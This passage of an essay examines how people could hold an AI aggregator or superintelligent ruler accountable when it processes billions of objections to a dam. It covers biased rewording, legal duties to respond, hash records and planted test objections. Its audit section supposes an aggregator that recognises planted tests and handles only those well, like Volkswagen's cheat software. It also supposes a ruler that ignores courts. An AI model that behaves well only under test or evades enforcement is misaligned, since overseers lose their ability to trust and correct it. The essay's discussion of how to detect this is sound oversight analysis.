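Suppose the average opinion of the reservoir is 0.40, which is mildly against, λ is 0.2, and the system moves every message a tenth of the way towards 0.80. One round of edits raises the average by 0.04. The multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so the average eventually rises by 0.11 to 0.51, which is mildly in favour. In simulations on part of Twitter's real network, where 60 per cent of users had a model edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

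That is a model of a social network, and real people may not update their opinions so mechanically. An aggregator that merges objections in stages could build up a bias without changing anyone's mind, because each level rewrites the text from the level below. If each of ten levels moved a statement a tenth of the remaining distance towards the aggregator's neutral point, the final text would be 65 per cent of the way there, but someone who compared two neighbouring levels might see nothing wrong.

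A single instruction can create a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. They ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed one guideline, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the gap was no longer statistically significant. A ruler could add a similar sentence to its aggregator's instructions and still truthfully say that it had not removed any objections.

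A model's stated opinion of dams wouldn't reliably predict how it edits objections to them. The correlation between the models' stated opinions and the bias in their edits was only 0.41, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. An auditor would have to compare the objections before and after editing.

### The duty to respond

In US law, an agency that invites comments on a proposed rule must respond to the significant ones, and a court can set the rule aside if it doesn't. A recent leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to impose one plan on 23 states to reduce the ozone pollution that drifts across their borders. It assumed that all 23 would take part when it chose the level of spending beyond which further measures would bring little improvement.

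Commenters warned that this level might change if some states dropped out. The EPA issued the plan anyway, with a clause saying it would still apply to whichever states remained. Court orders in other cases eventually kept out 12 states, which accounted for more than 70 per cent of the emissions the plan was supposed to address. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it. The majority found that the EPA had "sidestepped" the warning, because the clause didn't explain why the same measures would still make sense with fewer states.

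An agency can meet its duty to answer an objection without agreeing with it. The EPA could presumably have done so with an analysis showing that the measures were still worth their cost. The Court's order was temporary, and the Court didn't find that the plan was bad.

The majority relied on what the commenters had pointed out, not on how many of them there were. Under the same duty, the reservoir's ruler would owe the three engineers an explanation about the fault. It would owe much less to several hundred million people who said only that they disliked dams, since the number of comments alone doesn't bind an agency. The majority also held that challengers don't have to make exactly the same argument in court as they made to the agency, as long as the agency had notice of the point. That would help people whose advocates express a sound point clumsily.

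According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, Justice Barrett argued in her dissent that the Court itself was the first to raise the objection that the EPA supposedly ignored. She also said that suspending the plan over an unanswered comment would harm public health. If the reservoir's cities have no safe water, a long court case over a missing reply would also lead to deaths.

Courts sometimes go further than suspending a rule. Cooley PubCo (2024) mentions a case in which a court threw out a rule on companies buying back their own shares, partly because the agency had failed to respond to comments.

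But the duty hasn't necessarily made agencies listen better. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes industry and interest groups that comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. Agencies respond by essentially finishing a rule before they ask for comments, then writing the final version to survive in court. The farmer could get a thorough reply from an agency that had made up its mind long before she objected.

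### When the agency uses AI

US agencies have begun using AI for some of this work. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and people generally cannot explain how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports similar concerns about the Trump administration's use of AI to cut regulations.

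Public Citizen describes a planned tool called SweetREX, which was still in development in August 2025. It could pick regulations to abolish, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of public comments and draft the final rule, so the same program would write the plan and assess objections to it. Agencies would decide how much human oversight to require.

Agencies already pay contractors to read and summarise comments. The difficulty in giving this work to a language model is checking the result. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that a lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but not the claim that it is consistent with all of them. Checking that a summary has missed no significant comment may be as much work as reading the comments again. If nobody can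 practically check the summary, Ascher thinks using a model might not be appropriate.

Another post on Notice & Comment argues that courts also need at least information on how a model was trained, to judge whether improper considerations influenced the rule. The regulations under which agencies buy most commercial AI systems make this information hard to obtain. Commenters could ask for it, and Ascher thinks an agency probably owes a reasoned response to comments that argue for disclosure. Likewise, the 8 billion advocates could object to the aggregator as well as to the dam.

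### A record of what happened to each objection

A duty to reply would demand much less of the ruler than of a US agency. Generating 8 billion replies of 150 words would cost roughly $800,000 at GPT-6 Luna's list price. The ruler could send every farmer a personal reply about her orchard and still change nothing. For the duty to be useful, the ruler would also have to record what happened to each objection: which others the aggregator merged it with, which statement it went into, what the ruler decided about that statement, and why.

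People also need to know that the ruler hasn't secretly deleted anything from the record. The aggregator could hash every objection, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one short code covered all 8 billion, then publish that code. Each advocate would need only 33 other hashes to check that its objection was included, and changing any objection later would produce a different code. This works only if everyone sees the same code, and it proves that the aggregator received an objection, not that anyone considered it.

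The accountable mediator that Zaghouani proposes would trace each clause of a summary back to the contributions behind it. One way to test this is to remove a contribution, generate the text again and check whether the clause changes. With 8 billion objections, this test would often be misleading. If thousands of growers made the same point, removing one grower's objection would change nothing, so every grower would appear to have had no influence. To detect their influence, the aggregator would have to remove the whole group's objections at once.

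Participants in Zaghouani's design can challenge a clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times a round, and reviewers aim to settle each challenge within four hours. Advocates would have to start most challenges, since few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents. For 50,000 participants, Zaghouani estimates $800 in computing costs and at least 24 hours of human review. At the same rates, 8 billion participants would require $128 million and a year's work from about 1,900 reviewers. These figures are rough because the design is still untested.

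A reply is easier to contest if the ruler says what evidence would change its decision. For example, the ruler might tell the engineer that it rejects her warning because its survey found solid rock, but that it will reconsider if a borehole beside the tunnel shows fractures.

### Who runs the aggregator

These records are of little use if the ruler writes them. A separate body, with a budget that the ruler can't cut, should choose the aggregator's models, write its instructions and keep the record. It should also publish the instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias to one guideline because X had published Grok's instructions.

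Since reading objections takes so little compute, two bodies could each process all of them with different models, and people could investigate the cases where the results differed. The two models may miss the same things, though, and if a superintelligent ruler had built both, they would be separate in name only.

### Planted objections

Outsiders can test an aggregator without understanding how it works. They write objections, knowing where each one should go, have volunteers submit them among the real ones, and count how many get there with their point intact. An aggregator that loses 1 per cent of such objections has about a 5 per cent chance of losing none of 300. So if all 300 arrive intact, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the loss rate is below about 1 per cent. If one is lost, that limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

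A loss rate of 1 per cent may still be too high, because if 8,000 objections deserve an expert's attention, about 80 would never get it. The result also applies only to objections like the planted ones. Planting 300 clear English reports about geology wouldn't show how the aggregator treats a refusal dictated in a language that few people speak, so the testers would need 300 of each kind. To detect biased rewording, they could plant matched pairs, such as equally strong arguments that the dam is too high and that it is too low, and compare how much the aggregator changes each.

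Testing the system with planted objections works only if it can't recognise them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Similarly, an aggregator that recognised planted objections could handle them perfectly and lose the real ones. A superintelligent aggregator might well recognise them by their style.

The safest remedy is to choose the test cases from the real objections after the aggregator has published its results and can no longer change them. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly include none of the rare objections that matter most, so outside experts could instead nominate important ones without seeing how the aggregator had treated them. Ascher suggests a similar check for agencies, comparing a model's summary with a sample of comments they already consider significant. Experts can't nominate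 objections they haven't noticed, so planted objections would still be useful.

### Thresholds the ruler can't waive

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a European Union procedure that obliges the European Commission to respond to objections from national parliaments. Parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something member states should decide themselves. If parliaments holding a third of the votes do so within eight weeks, the Commission must review the proposal, though it can then keep it unchanged. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked political support among governments, not because the parliaments were right.

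The reservoir needs thresholds with stronger consequences, such as these:

- If a credible report of physical danger has no answer, the ruler may not fill the lake.
- If the aggregator loses more than 1 per cent of the test objections, it must process all of them again before the ruler decides.
- If a fifth of the valley's residents contest the ruler's reply, an independent body reviews it before anyone has to move.

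In Zaghouani's design, support from about a fifth of active participants forces a reconsideration. That would be about 1.6 billion people if all 8 billion took part, but 8,000 if only the valley's residents did. So whoever sets a threshold must also decide whose objections count towards it, and should do both before any objections arrive.

A threshold also needs someone who can enforce it. Courts can enforce one against an agency. A superintelligent ruler might ignore a court, in which case people would need to keep control of something it can't do without, such as the gates that hold back the water.

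### The case against relying on any of this

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models are the wrong tool for settling conflicts of interest. People who lose a vote can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. But if a model decides against them, they can't inspect the process or rule out manipulation. Lazar and Manuali think settling such conflicts requires a procedure that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, like a majority vote with constitutional protection for minorities and basic rights.

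Lazar and Manuali are also wary of summaries. Models tend to keep common points and drop rare but important ones, and in one analysis of comments to a US agency about AI, they subtly changed what people had meant. Lazar and Manuali want models held to a higher standard than people, because human summarisers make different mistakes from one another, while a single model repeats its bias everywhere. This evidence comes from older models, and the two expect that models could become much better at drawing out what the public thinks if researchers first define what a good summary is.

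Their argument is strongest against letting a model decide. The safeguards above use models to find and sort objections, and published rules determine when a plan must stop. Anyone can understand a rule that lets 8,000 residents trigger a review. But the ruler still has to weigh the valley against the cities, and if the ruler is an AI system, their argument applies in full.

Even an accurate summary can leave out something useful. In *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Schneier and Sanders warn that condensing comments loses "individuality, personality, and relationships". An official who reads only the summary may never learn that the engineer knows such slopes well and could advise on the dam for years. Schneier and Sanders also suggest using AI to pick out comments that differ from the rest. That would recover her argument, but the official would still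 have to meet her to judge what she knows, since her advocate may have written every word.

Rost doubts that people could hold a superintelligent ruler to account. He considers a favourable case, in which a single system has a limited mandate, sincerely tries to fulfil it, and governs only as long as people renew its authority. He assesses this arrangement on six dimensions and finds structural failures on four, which come from the gap in ability between the system and the people rather than from a particular design.

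| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess its reasons? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Do people control its power to interfere with them? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
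| Accountability | Can people question and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Rost adds that checks which normally back each other up would fail together under a superintelligent ruler. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governors and replace them. But every check on a superintelligent ruler relies on people's ability to judge its performance, which they would lose.

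One could object that nothing much cleverer than people could meet standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, such as courts and central banks. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent one could ever meet them.

A better reply is that some checks require very little judgement. People don't have to understand the ruler's reasoning to count how many of 300 test objections arrived, though they do have to keep the ruler from recognising the test. Rost himself suggests using several systems that check each other, and limiting them to areas where people can assess the results. Water supply partly qualifies, since anyone can see whether the taps run, but people may not learn that the hillside is unstable until it slides.

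### Reasons nobody can follow

Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque from reasoning that is incomprehensible. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use software that estimated the risk of reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. That method was opaque, but people could have understood it if the developer had disclosed it. A superintelligent ruler might disclose everything and still be incomprehensible. Rost expects this to be normal, because a ruler that used only reasoning people could follow would lose much of its advantage.

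Suppose the ruler tells the engineers that the hillside is safe, for reasons no human can follow. The engineers could still test the conclusion by choosing ten places to drill and having the ruler publish, before drilling starts, what each borehole will show. Ten correct predictions wouldn't prove the hillside was safe, but they would be better evidence than a simplified explanation, which the ruler could make convincing whether or not it was true.

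A good record of predictions might justify trusting the ruler's judgment about rock. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it, even when they don't understand its reasoning. But they must be able to judge its record independently, and a superintelligent ruler could influence the measures they use. That is a good reason to let the engineers choose where to drill.

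The farmer needs a different kind of answer. Experts can test the rainfall and demand forecasts on her behalf, and her advocate may understand more of them than she does, but how much her home should count against other people's water is a moral judgement. The ruler should be able to tell her who gains, how much, which alternatives it rejected and why her loss didn't change the result. If it can't explain this in terms she could dispute, it hasn't justified the decision to her, even if the decision is correct.

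The people who refuse to give up the burial ground can keep refusing even if they fully understand the ruler's reasons. A clear explanation doesn't give the ruler their consent.
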